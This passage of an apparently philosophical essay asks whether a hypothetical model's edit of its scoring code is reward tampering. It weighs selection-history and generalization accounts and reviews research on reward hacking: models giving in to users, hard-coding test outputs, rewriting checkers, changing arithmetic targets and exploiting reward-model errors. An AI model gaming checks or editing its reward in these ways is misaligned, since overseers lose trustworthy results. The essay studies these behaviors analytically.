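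Machado tested something close to this suggestion in experiments that Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* summarizes. Pigeons received food for any sequence of eight pecks with enough switches between the keys. They could have kept repeating one sequence, but they produced many. Reinforcing a narrow class, switching keys, had produced behavior that looks like the product of a wide one. Switching did not explain all the variation, because birds that had to avoid their last 25 sequences eventually varied more.

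Doughty and Galizio take a position between the two. They think birds do learn a general class, but its members may be pairs of consecutive pecks rather than whole sequences. The birds would learn to avoid both long runs on one key and constant switching, which would produce varied sequences. Varying would then be a real class, but a narrower one than the experimenters described.

The evidence so far favors caution about claiming that reward has strengthened "varying". Nergaard and Holth argue that no experiment has yet ruled out the effects of extinction, and they recommend using distinct movements instead of sequences of pecks, because their repetition is easier to see. The same caution applies to "by any available means". A developer could reward praise, agreement and jokes, lower the score of each when the model overuses it, and end up with a model that has many ways of scoring well.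 These could be separate habits that each gain and lose strength, rather than members of one general class.

On the extinction account, new behavior appears mainly when old behavior is no longer rewarded. In the hypothetical case, praise was still scoring 8 when the model edited the code, so extinction cannot explain the edit. But ruling it out doesn't establish a general class of behavior, because the model may have made the edit for a reason unrelated to its earlier rewards.

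### Using the edit to classify the edit

A developer would be arguing in a circle if they used the reward edit to show that the model had learned a wide class, and then used that class to show that the edit is an instance of the behavior that training produced. The class would include the edit only because the developer had defined it to fit what the model did. If the model had gone on from flattery to writing poems about rivers, the same argument would show that training had produced a class containing both.

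In another passage from the same chapter, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation also quotes, Skinner allows only experiment as a principle for defining classes of behavior. A defender of the wide description who accepts this rule therefore needs other experiments, and can't rely on the argument that "satisfying the evaluator by any available means" is a more natural category than one that includes river poems.

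In the maze, a single left turn from the south arm is weak evidence that a rat knows where the food is, since a rat with no preference would turn left half the time. But suppose the rat also takes a new shortcut to the food, and loses its preference for the west arm when its hippocampus is silenced. The claim that it has learned the place then has support apart from the left turn, and can explain that turn without circularity.

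For the model, the developer should set the edit aside and determine the class of behavior with probes that do not involve the scoring code. Researchers have also used this method on language models. One probe could give the model a user who dislikes praise but will agree, before reading the answer, to rate it highly. Another could let the model choose which of two users will rate it, when one gives everyone an 8. A third could tell it that a program will count its sources without checking whether they exist.

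If the model only praises users, the evidence favors a narrow class. If it also asks for the rating in advance, chooses the generous user and invents sources, it has used several means that training never rewarded, and the developer has grounds to predict a reward edit before looking for one. A model might instead find new ways to please people but never seek a rating that doesn't depend on the quality of its answer. That would suggest a class that includes many ways of winning the user's approval but excludes the edit.

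A probe can also remove information. Goodman describes a version of the maze task for people in which participants explore a virtual maze surrounded by mountains and trees. The researchers then hide the landscape behind walls. Participants who have memorized a series of turns make few errors, while those who relied on the landscape make more. A developer could similarly remove every clue about how an answer will be scored and see whether the model's flattery changes.

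Probes must not train the behavior they test. Asem and Holland gave no reward on probe trials and worried that this might disturb what the rats had learned, so they tested some groups more often than others. They found that the frequency of testing had no significant effect on performance in training. A developer can avoid this problem more easily with a model by running each probe on a separate copy without updating its weights.

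A successful prediction does not show that the behavior became more common because of the reward, as Catania requires. To show that, the developer needs a comparison. One option, similar to a yoked control, is a copy of the original model that receives the same scores in random order, whatever it answers. But Nergaard and Holth's criticism would apply here too, because such a copy has learned no consistent behavior and so differs from the flatterer in more ways than not being rewarded for praise. A copy that earned the same scores for writing short sentences would be a better comparison. If that copy edits its scoring code as often as the flatterer does, rewarding flattery in particular did not produce the edits.

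### Whether history still matters

If probes fix the class, it is less clear what the training history contributes. In Asem and Holland's experiment with sugar pellets, each rat had earned its food by always making the same turn to the same place, but on the first probe 12 rats went to the place and 4 made the usual turn. The two groups differed in how they were disposed to behave, but selected-effect functions are supposed to depend on the past.

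One reply is that Catania's definition is partly historical, since a functional class has to result from reward. Suppose a network with the same weights as the flatterer came about by accident, without training. It would behave identically on every probe, but it would have no functional class in Catania's sense because no reward produced its behavior. Present dispositions therefore determine how broad the class is only if the behavior is a product of reward.

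Packard and McGaugh's experiment gives another reason to keep the history. An ordinary probe on Day 16 would have shown that the rats had learned a turn, but not that they had gone to the place on Day 8 and that going to the place had therefore probably earned much of the early food.

These replies still give history a role, but a smaller one than it has in selected-effect accounts of function. The probe from the south arm can show that a rat learned the place, but not that food favored learning the place over learning the turn, because both brought the same food on every training trial. The probe shows what reward produced, which can include things that reward did not select for. Anyone who fixes the description by generalization would therefore have to revise the historical criterion for tampering, so that an edit counts if it belongs to a class of behavior that resulted from rewarding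 the model for something other than doing its task, whether or not training selected that class over a narrower one.

If the functional class includes whatever the learner goes on to do, the learner can never make a mistake. Frogs that snap at flies also snap at pellets, so under the revision pellets fall within the frog's functional class. But philosophers turned to selection history so that they could say a frog is wrong to snap at a pellet.

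One way to avoid this is to use generalization and history for different purposes. How the frog generalizes shows that snapping at a pellet is the same type of behavior as snapping at a fly. Its history shows that the snap at the pellet failed, because the outcome that preserved the behavior was a meal. Likewise, a model's edit could be the same type of behavior as flattery and still fail. If the model used any means it could find on every other probe, its edit would probably be more of the same behavior. But if the user's approval sustained that behavior in training, an edit that raises the stored score without pleasing anyone has failed, as the snap at the pellet did.

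## The view that no single description is correct

Anyone who uses generalization to decide what type of act the edit is, and history to decide whether it succeeded, is already working with two descriptions of one behavior. Some philosophers think this is unavoidable because a history of selection never singles out one description. Jerry Fodor concludes from this that there are no facts about what selection favored a trait for, while pluralists conclude that several descriptions are correct at once.

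### Fodor's argument

Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, starts from a logical difference between "select" and "select for". If selection keeps a mechanism that catches flies, and all the flies nearby are small black dots, then selection has also kept a mechanism that catches small black dots. But if selection kept the mechanism *for* catching flies, it does not follow that selection kept it for catching dots. "Believes" works like "select for", since someone can believe that Venus is the Morning Star without believing that it is the Evening Star.

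So something has to make the claim about flies true and the claim about dots false. The frogs' actual history cannot do this if every snap at a fly was also a snap at a dot. Fodor therefore turns to counterfactuals, such as whether selection would still have favored these frogs if most of the dots had been pellets. He can think of only two things that could settle that question.

An agent's intention is one thing that can settle which description of selection is correct. Suppose a grandmother breeds zinnias to sell, and the plants with the most elaborate roots fetch the best prices. She selects for price and not for roots, even if every plant she keeps has elaborate roots, because price is her aim. Her aim also settles what she would do if buyers came to prefer short roots. Natural selection has no aims, so it cannot settle the correct description in this way.

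The other is a law. A law that animals with one trait outcompete animals with another would hold for possible animals as well as actual ones. Fodor doubts that any such laws exist, because the value of a trait depends on the rest of the animal and on its surroundings. Being green may help an animal on a green background, unless it also hides the animal from potential mates. Similarly, he thinks there is no general truth that large size helps, not even one that other factors obscure.

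Fodor concludes that there is very likely no such thing as selection for a trait. That leaves historical narratives, such as the explanation that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for a cavalry charge. This explanation may be correct even though no law connects mud with defeat. But on Fodor's view, such narratives don't support claims about what would have happened otherwise. He accepts that species evolved from common ancestors but doubts that adaptation explains how.

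The argument also applies to learning from reward. In a footnote, Fodor compares "what is selected for" with "what is reinforced" and says that neither allows a direct inference from effects to causes.

### Sober's reply

Selection for a trait just means that the trait caused its bearers to do better than the alternatives. Sober points out that Fodor's conclusion therefore implies that no trait ever caused better survival and reproduction in any population. But biologists think they have excellent evidence that resistance to the insecticide DDT did so in agricultural pests, so Sober takes the conclusion as proof that one of the premises is false.

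The premise that only agents or laws could settle the counterfactuals is an obvious one to doubt. Fodor grants that the structure of Sober's sorting toy settles what the toy sorts for, and Sober asks why mechanisms in nature could not do the same. Fodor notes that the toy would sort even a single ball, whereas natural selection needs competitors. In training, answers do compete for probability, and the developer also knows the mechanism that decides between them.

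Sober also rejects the argument against laws. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the Sun, the Moon and everything else with mass, but Sober notes that this only means the law must take each of them into account. Laws of selection must likewise take the environment into account. Sober's example is R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio, which assumes that mating is random and that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. If males outnumber females in such a population, there is selection for producing daughters. Suppose 60 males and 40 females have 120 young. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average two offspring each and the females three. A parent who produces a daughter can therefore expect more grandchildren than one who produces a son. This would be true of any population, real or hypothetical, that met the conditions.

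Fodor compares being selected for with being rich. People get rich by inheritance, luck, robbery and many other ways, so there is no theory of getting rich as such. Sober agrees that instances of selection have little in common, but replies that the same is true of forces. Physics has separate laws for gravity and electrical force, but a single set of laws for what any force does to a moving body. In training, the reasons that praise pleases users may have nothing in common with the reasons that long lists of citations score well with a grading program, but the update formula describes what a high score does in both cases.

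Fodor later defended a weaker claim. Replying to critics in the paperback of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini accept that when two traits occur together, there is a fact about which one causes fitness, and that scientists can discover it. They deny only that the theory of natural selection can distinguish the trait that causes fitness from the one that accompanies it.

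### What the argument would do to the tampering criterion

If there were no facts about what training selected for, the historical criterion for tampering would never apply. It would exclude not only the first-time edit but also a new edit by a model that training had rewarded 50 times for editing its scoring code.

Replacing "selection for" with "selection of" would make the criterion far too broad. If the answers with praise had happened to be longer, any long answer would belong to a selected type. A historical narrative would not be a substitute either. It could explain how the 800 answers changed the model, but it would not show whether they belong with a new act, which it does not cover.

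Fodor's argument is much less of a problem for explanations of training than for explanations of evolution, because the update formula applies to every answer and so supports claims about what would have happened if an answer had scored differently. The weaker claim in the paperback is not a problem here, because a developer who wants to classify one model's edit needs the causal facts about one training run, not a general theory of which behaviors earn reward.

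Fodor's other option, an agent's intentions, might seem to apply to training, since developers carry it out. In the same reply, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that we can find out what animal breeders selected for by asking them. Breeders who wanted better wool or more milk also got floppy ears and curly tails, but did not select for them. A developer would presumably say that the aim was accurate and useful answers. By that standard, the praise was a by-product like the floppy ears, and training selected for neither flattery nor editing. The criterion would then excuse almost everything, since developers seldom intend to reward anything except the task.

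But the grandmother chooses each zinnia herself, whereas the developer used a training algorithm that strengthened whichever answers scored above average. The answers with praise were no more accurate or useful than the others, so the qualities the developer had in mind did not affect which answers the algorithm strengthened. The developer's intention matters to whether training went wrong, but we can't infer from it what training selected.

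### Several correct descriptions

Sober's reply establishes that there are facts about what caused the high scores, but there were several causes. Goode and Griffiths accept a description for each cause. According to Artiga, they think "fitness-enhancing thing" may suit population genetics as a description of what the frog detects, while "fly" suits ecology and "moving black dot" suits neuroanatomy. They call this "a genuine indeterminacy but a harmless one", because each description belongs to a different explanation.

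Three descriptions of the flattering model could likewise all be right at once. An engineer comparing training algorithms would say that the model learned to get reward, because the algorithm receives only numbers. Someone studying why users rate the model highly would say that it learned to please them. A researcher tracing activity inside the network might say that it learned to praise opinions.

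Artiga objects that what the frog represents would then depend on the observer's purposes. Theories that base content on function are supposed to explain representation without relying on anyone's thoughts or interests, so accepting this solution would mean giving up that aim. Artiga concedes that the objection will not trouble anyone who already considers the aim hopeless. The objection is harder to dismiss in a dispute over tampering, because two developers could agree on every fact about the model and its training, disagree about whether the edit was tampering, and both be right because they were asking for different reasons.

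A pluralist can reply that our interests affect only which true description we mention, not which descriptions are true. Bergman defends such a view, indeterminacy realism, on which the frog's state has several contents and a complete account of the state has to list them all. Donald Davidson's view of indeterminacy is different, because it allows several complete and equally good descriptions of the same facts.

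Bergman argues mainly from the fact that philosophers disagree about the frog even before they apply their theories. Some want the content to make sense of the frog's behavior, which favors "fly" or "food". Others want it to reflect what the frog can tell apart, which favors "small, dark, moving thing". Bergman thinks the best explanation is that each side has noticed something real. Disagreement alone would be weak evidence for this, since philosophers disagree about many questions that may have one right answer, but the argument is stronger because each side can also point to a condition that helped the frog's ancestors succeed.

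This view accepts several contents, but not just any content. Bergman contrasts the frog with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Everything someone has done with the word "plus" so far fits addition, but it also fits a rule that agrees with addition for small numbers and gives different results for larger ones. If past use were the only constraint, any future use would be as good as any other. Selection history is stricter, because a content has to be a condition that helped explain past success. In the model's case, it still allows "raising the stored score", which helped explain why the praise persisted.

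### Two tests for an indeterminate theory

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, proposes judging indeterminate theories by the same standards as other theories. A theory is theoretically adequate if it accounts for the role content plays in explanations. It is extensionally adequate if it accounts for the contents people attribute.

A state's content is supposed to set a standard for error, make sense of behavior and indicate something about the world. Bergman argues that a state with several contents can do all of this, because each content supplies part of a "mosaic" of norms. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its state correctly represents the pellet as a small moving thing but wrongly represents it as an insect. Correctness then becomes a matter of degree. Philosophers usually treat truth as all or nothing, so Bergman suggests that correctness in a frog's state may differ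 from truth.

The contents also have to be compatible, so no state could indicate both that an insect is present and that none is. "Speck" and "insect" are compatible because an insect flying past is also a speck.

Bergman suggests going further and using Manolo Martínez's analysis to measure how well each content fulfills its role. We can try this on the enlarged record, in which the model praised 400 users who liked praise and 100 who did not. Suppose all 500 had stated an opinion and some signal inside the model triggered the praise.

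| Possible content of the signal | How often it was true | Average score when true |
|---|---|---|
| This user has stated an opinion | 100% | 7.0 |
| This user will enjoy praise | 80% | 8.0 |
| Praise will score well here | 80% | 8.0 |

"This user has stated an opinion" is the most reliable content. The other two better explain why praising was worthwhile, but they do equally well on both measures because enjoyment and high scores always occurred together. The measures therefore add detail to the pluralist's account but don't help decide whether the selected behavior extends as far as the stored score, the question that matters for the edit.

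Indeterminacy has an advantage on extensional adequacy because it explains why careful researchers attribute different contents to the same state, but it has more trouble explaining why each of them attributes only one. To explain this, Bergman borrows from Frances Egan, who regards such attributions as practical tools for researchers and not as reports of an objective fact. Bergman accepts that convenience guides the choice but holds that researchers choose among contents the state really has. A simple version of the theory also counts the image on the frog's retina as a content, which hardly anyone accepts. Bergman leaves open whether to accept that result or make the theory stricter.

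Artiga also worries that if the contents of frogs' states are indeterminate, it would be hard to avoid saying the same of more complex animals, whose states seem to have definite contents. Bergman answers that learning and inference reduce indeterminacy. A frog might learn to ignore moving dots after hearing the pop of a BB gun. If its state meant only "moving dot", the frog would have learned to ignore things the state was supposed to indicate. It makes more sense to say that the state meant "fly" or "something edible" all along, and that the frog got better at recognizing one. Similarly, if a model learned during training to stop praising whenever a note warned that the user's rating would not count, its signal would more plausibly be about the score than the user's enjoyment. The flatterer in the hypothetical case had no such notes, so its training gives less reason to prefer one content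 over another.

### Giving a verdict on the edit

A biologist can report that a frog hit a small moving thing but got no food, without deciding whether the snap was a success. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a model may not be able to leave such a question open. If the rule is to withdraw any model that tampers with its reward, the developer needs a yes or a no, and the answer depends on which admissible description the developer uses.

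The table applies three of them, from narrow to wide, to four possible acts. "Evaluator" again means the whole scoring process.

| Act | Flattering the user | Winning the user's approval by any available means | Satisfying the evaluator by any available means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful flattery in a new language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A joke that the user enjoys | No | Yes | Yes |
| The first-time edit | No | No | Yes |
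| A poem about rivers that pleases nobody and scores badly | No | No | No |

Goode and Griffiths's pluralism suggests that whether the edit belongs to the selected type depends on the purpose of the description. If the purpose is prediction, the best description is the one that best forecasts what the model will do when it gets new options. If the model also seeks out generous raters and invents sources when a program counts them, the wide description forecasts its behavior better, and the edit is another instance of the selected type. If the purpose is to blame the developer for what training encouraged, the narrow description may be fairer, because the developer rewarded flattery and never gave the model a file to edit. The edit would then, without contradiction, belong to the selected type for prediction but not for blame.

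An advantage of this view is that people have to say why they want to know. But they can also choose whichever purpose gives the verdict they want, as a company might if it preferred not to report the edit. Even after naming a purpose, people may still disagree about how broad the description should be. Someone could blame the developer for rewarding anything that raised scores without improving the answers, which is again a broad description. If the purpose is prediction, people need probes as well as the training record.

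Another response is to call the verdict indeterminate whenever admissible descriptions disagree. This resembles supervaluationism, a theory of vague words such as "tall", which holds that a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. On this view, the flattery in a new language belongs to the selected type, the poem does not, and the joke and the edit are indeterminate. If a model had already been rewarded for 50 edits, another edit would determinately belong to the selected type, because even a narrow description of that history, such as "changing the scoring code", covers it.

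For the flatterer, though, this answer gives the developer little to act on, because it puts the edit in the same category as a harmless joke. It also depends entirely on which descriptions are admissible. Removing the wide description puts the edit definitely outside the selected type, so the original dispute becomes a dispute about which descriptions to admit. Bergman notes that supervaluationism has a similar problem, since it needs a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable ways of making "tall" precise.

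The word "indeterminate" is also misleading here, because it suggests a borderline case. Bergman originally defended indeterminacy by comparing it with vagueness but now thinks the two are probably different. With "tall", it is unclear whether any particular height is the right cutoff, whereas the frog's state clearly meets the condition for having each of its contents. The edit is not borderline either, since it clearly flatters nobody and raises the stored score.

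A developer can keep that information by reporting the narrowest admissible description that covers the act. In the table, this means reading each row from the left and stopping at the first "yes". The new flattery counts as flattering the user, the joke as winning the user's approval, and the edit only as satisfying the evaluator by any available means. A reader of this report can see how far the edit is from anything training rewarded and can still work out a verdict for a particular purpose, neither of which is possible from the word "indeterminate".

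The report does not settle whether the edit is tampering, so an organization that needs a yes or a no must still set a rule for how broad a description it will accept. It can at least do so before anyone knows which model the rule will affect. The rule also has to exclude descriptions contrived to cover a particular act. For example, "flattering the user or editing the scoring code" covers the edit and is narrower than the wide description. The training history rules out this description, but someone could write a similar one for any act. Bergman thinks a theory of content may rely on a distinction between natural and contrived resemblances without defining it, and a developer would probably have to do the same.

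Another problem is that the developer would report an edit by the arithmetic model the same way as an edit by the flatterer. The criterion also depends on whether a model got its earlier rewards by doing its task, so the developer has to report that too.

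## Whether language models learn the narrow class or the wide one

An organization's choice of how broad a description to accept doesn't determine what its model learned. If the correct description depends on how the learner generalizes, it has to be found by experiment. Researchers have trained language models on one way of scoring well and then measured how often the models use other ways. If the training makes an untrained behavior more common, that behavior belongs to the same functional class as the trained one.

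### From sycophancy to gaming tests

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies three forms of it. A sycophantic model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. A model with length bias pads its answers. A model that games coding tests writes the visible tests' expected outputs straight into its program, or changes what the tests check.

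Their method uses reinforcement learning to train a language model, the Hacker, against a fixed reward model. A second network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. With R as the reward model's score, the Hacker's reward is

R + 0.5 log A.

The second term penalizes the Hacker for arousing suspicion. The penalty is about 0.05 when A is 0.9 and about 1.15 when A is 0.1. Another penalty keeps the Hacker close to the model it started from.

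The starting rates in the table match those of Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

| Hacker's training | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 4.2% |
| Sycophancy | Trained directly | 28.3% |
| Length bias | 41.8% | 22.6% |
| Code gaming | 58.7% | Trained directly |
| All three | 68.9% | 59.7% |

These effects are large. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly on each task raises sycophancy to 72.4% and code gaming to 61.3%. Training on code gaming therefore raised sycophancy about three-fifths as much as direct training does, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming about two-fifths as much. If "giving in to users" were the right description of what the sycophantic Hacker learned, its code should not have changed.

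The length bias result complicates this, because a Hacker that learned to pad its answers gamed code 22.6% of the time, nearly as often as one that learned sycophancy. Most of the increase may have little to do with sycophancy in particular. Perhaps all three hacks belong to one wide class. But every Hacker also earned reward for evading the Auditor, and learning to do that could by itself have led to gaming code. The published rates compare each Hacker only with the starting model, not with a model given the same training for something harmless.

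Sycophancy gives clearer evidence that the kind of hack matters, rising by 22.5 points after training on code gaming but by only 5.6 after training on length bias. The Auditors show the opposite pattern. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length bias detects the other fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploitative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The AUC drops to between 0.55 and 0.62 when one of the two domains is code gaming. Two hacks can thus leave quite different traces in the reward model, even when training a language model on one makes the other more common.

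The 28.3% figure is also limited as evidence about the reward edit, because it counts both hard-coding the expected outputs and changing the tests as code gaming. Of the two, only changing the tests closely resembles editing the scoring code.

### Rewriting the checker

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which tampering is easy to count. The model receives two files. One contains some numbers, a target and a blank for an arithmetic expression that reaches the target, and the other contains the program that checks the expression. The model returns both files and is rewarded if the check passes, so it can earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the target or rewriting the checker. The researchers separately work out whether the expression solves the original problem. If the check passes but the expression doesn't solve that problem, the model has hacked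 the reward.

Only two of eight models learned to hack when trained by reinforcement learning alone. The resistant models then received 15,599 worked answers from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated, before reinforcement learning was tried again. Several of them learned to hack within 100 training steps, and Qwen2.5-7B hacked in over 96% of its answers to a final test.

The researchers measured transfer on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and showed the models up to three tests per problem. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for a version of that model specialized in code. A third model, Qwen3-8B, reached 17%. On harder problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, the three models reached 14%, 10% and 10%, respectively.

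The hack also changed between tasks. On the arithmetic task, Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the checker. On HumanEval, the models hard-coded the expected outputs. For instance, when asked for a function that adds up squares, Qwen3-8B wrote one that returned 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9, as the visible tests required, and 0 for anything else. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models generalized a disposition to exploit the reward rather than a particular technique.

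A second result supports them. When they penalized hacks while training Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic, larger penalties reduced cheating from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. The penalty never applied to hard-coded outputs on programming problems, yet these became rarer along with the hacks it did apply to. Skinner's rule requires this kind of evidence to show that two responses belong to one class.

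The class may still be fairly narrow. The new problems came in the same two-file format, with the same statement that the model would earn reward only if the test passed. "Making the visible tests pass without solving the problem" covers everything these models did. The transfer also ran from a drastic hack to a milder one, whereas the dispute about the flatterer is about transfer from mild to drastic. A model that has learned to write in outputs might never rewrite a checker, even if transfer the other way happens readily.

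Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that learned to hack without any worked answers, bears more directly on first-time edits. All its hacks changed the target. In one example, it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It tried a few combinations, suggested that the problem might contain an error, and changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does, so the model must have first changed a target before this training had rewarded it for doing so. It was being trained on arithmetic and had no user to flatter. A first-time edit by a model trained to flatter is therefore weak evidence that rewarding flattery led to the edit. Using the edit to decide how to classify that same edit would also be circular.

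Transfer between similar hacks also occurs outside programming. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports on models that learned through reinforcement learning to find loopholes in regulations. Models trained only on historical regulations also found loopholes in two sets of invented ones. The best of them beat models trained directly on the invented sets by more than 15 percentage points. During training, earlier loopholes closed and stopped earning reward, so a model had to keep finding others. "Finding loopholes in rules" describes what it learned better than any list of the loopholes it used, but all of those loopholes were in regulations.

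### Five errors held out of training

The strongest evidence for a wide class comes from an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They trained the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit 47 of the errors and held out the other five. Those five included giving higher scores to answers in Spanish that mention a color, and to poems followed by extra rhymes about the task.

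The model first learned from 522,670 synthetic documents, such as news stories and abstracts, that described all 52 errors as real. It then learned from example answers that exploited 47 of the errors, after the researchers had removed every conversation in which one of the five held-out errors could have come up. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for exploiting the 47 and for hiding that it was doing so, but not for exploiting the held-out errors. The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had the chance.

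| Stage | The 47 trained errors | The 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates are above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway. By the end, the model exploited the held-out errors at least as often as the trained ones. Two other sets of five held-out errors gave similar results.

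Training on some of the errors made the model exploit the held-out ones more often. A narrow description such as "using the 47 tricks" can't account for this. Neither can the documents alone, because after the first stage the model knew about the held-out errors but exploited them only slightly more often than before. The functional class was therefore larger than the descriptive class.

But the documents had already grouped the errors, presenting all 52 as findings of a single fictional Oxford study on what reward models wrongly score highly. When the researchers left the documents out, the model exploited errors much less. The examples also reflected the wide class, because the researchers produced them by telling a copy of the model to maximize its reward-model score, then deleted this instruction before training on its answers. So the model didn't have to put the wide class together from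 47 unrelated habits. The experiment shows that a model will extend what it learns to a group it already knows about, but not that rewarding flattery would create such a group in a model that had never connected flattery with scoring code.

Marks and colleagues ran another test that relies less on the documents. They gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new error in reward models, such as giving higher scores to needless blocks of code. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer exploited the new error. For comparison, they repeated the test with articles about the tastes of other judges, such as mathematicians. At first the model followed the supposed tastes of reward models no more than those of other judges, but as training on the 47 errors went on, it increasingly favored those of reward models. General suggestibility doesn't explain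 this difference. The model had apparently learned something close to "do what reward models score highly", which covers ways of getting a high score that came up only after training.

Even this class need not include a reward edit. Every error in the experiment concerned the content or style of an answer, so the model adapted its answers to the scoring but never changed the scoring itself.

### Forcing a model to learn the narrow class

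Work on emergent misalignment offers the most direct comparison for studying why a model learns a wide class or a narrow one when both fit the training data. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on example answers that it learns to imitate. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on harmful examples from one subject, such as bad medical advice, leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Here the narrow class is "giving bad medical advice" and the wide one is "giving harmful answers".

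*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained to learn the narrow class with models trained to learn the wide one. In the team's early results, a model given ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not reliably prevent the general misalignment. When one example in six was bad, the model still became generally misaligned, and when about one in twelve was bad, it hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

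What worked was to penalize any change in the model's behavior outside medicine. The quantity that training reduced became

L = L(medical) + λ D(original, new).

The first term, the loss, measures how poorly the new model predicts the bad medical advice. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's on questions about other subjects. It is zero when both models give every next word the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. λ sets how much weight D gets. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

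With a smaller λ, some models only appeared narrow. They gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers scaled up the change that training had made to the network. An ordinary test would have missed a disposition that was already there, as it would have with the rats that still knew the place while making their usual turn.

The team then compared the narrow and general solutions in three setups. In the simplest, they trained only a single vector, which they added to the activity of one layer. The other two used adapters (small sets of extra weights) of different sizes.

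To compare efficiency, they multiplied each learned change by various factors and measured the loss on the medical examples. Even with the best factor for each, the general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one, and it usually got there with a smaller change to the network. To compare stability, they replaced each learned change x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y has the same length as x, so does x′, and a larger ε turns the change further from its original direction without making it bigger. At every noise level, the loss of the narrow solution rose more than that of the general one. Finally, they removed the penalty from models that had learned the narrow solution and went on training. The models became generally misaligned.

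A model that gives harmful answers on many subjects fits bad medical advice better than one that gives them only on medicine. One possible reason is that the narrow model has to recognize medical questions, and rare failures to do so can add a lot to the loss. The loss for an answer is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives it. Suppose the narrow model recognizes 98% of medical questions, and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5 when it does and 0.001 when it doesn't. Its average loss is 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.02 × 6.91, or about 0.82. A general model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.48 has a loss of about 0.73, even though it does slightly worse on 98% of the questions. However, models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so such failures may be too rare to matter.

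These results bear on the earlier problem of two policies that give the same answers in training. If their probabilities are exactly equal, reward cannot favor either. In an actual network, though, the two solutions differed slightly on the training examples, and the difference favored the wide one. Someone who thinks selection determines how to describe the behavior could count this as selection for the wide solution. The wide solution's advantage in efficiency and stability, however, depends on how the network already represents harmful answers, and so on what is easy for it to learn. That can explain why the functional class is wide, but Artiga's objection about hard-to-catch prey suggests it would be strange to let it determine what the training selected for.

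Like the 47 errors, the medical examples may convey the wide class. The researchers instructed another model to be subtly misaligned and had it write the bad advice. It may be easier to learn to imitate a model following this short, general instruction than to learn the same instruction restricted to medicine.

### Evidence that the wide class has limits

Several 2026 papers question how general the general solution is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts and weakens with distance. Before any fine-tuning, they measured distance by comparing a model's internal activity on a new prompt with its average activity on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation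 between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. The correlation may be this strong partly because they averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides differences between individual prompts.

They also rewrote training data in another format but kept the content. Bad medical advice became code that returned the same advice, and insecure code became advice about code. Such changes cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If models had only learned to be harmful, the format should have mattered much less.

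Soligo and colleagues report that models trained on different harmful datasets represent misalignment as the same single direction in their internal activity. Li and colleagues found that this holds for only some datasets. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.28%.

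Li and colleagues also deny that the models adopt an evil persona, because models instructed to be evil showed no overall link between distance and harmfulness. This argument is weaker than the others because the instructed models' average correlation, though close to zero, combined strong correlations in opposite directions. In one of the four models, the correlation was about as negative as after fine-tuning.

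A class can also be wide without being uniform. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data, and found almost no increase in bad behavior in models that had learned good answers to the same training prompts. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways, so "giving harmful answers" is too coarse a description of what any one of them learned. Domingues and colleagues consider it unsettled why narrow data has such broad effects, because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data.

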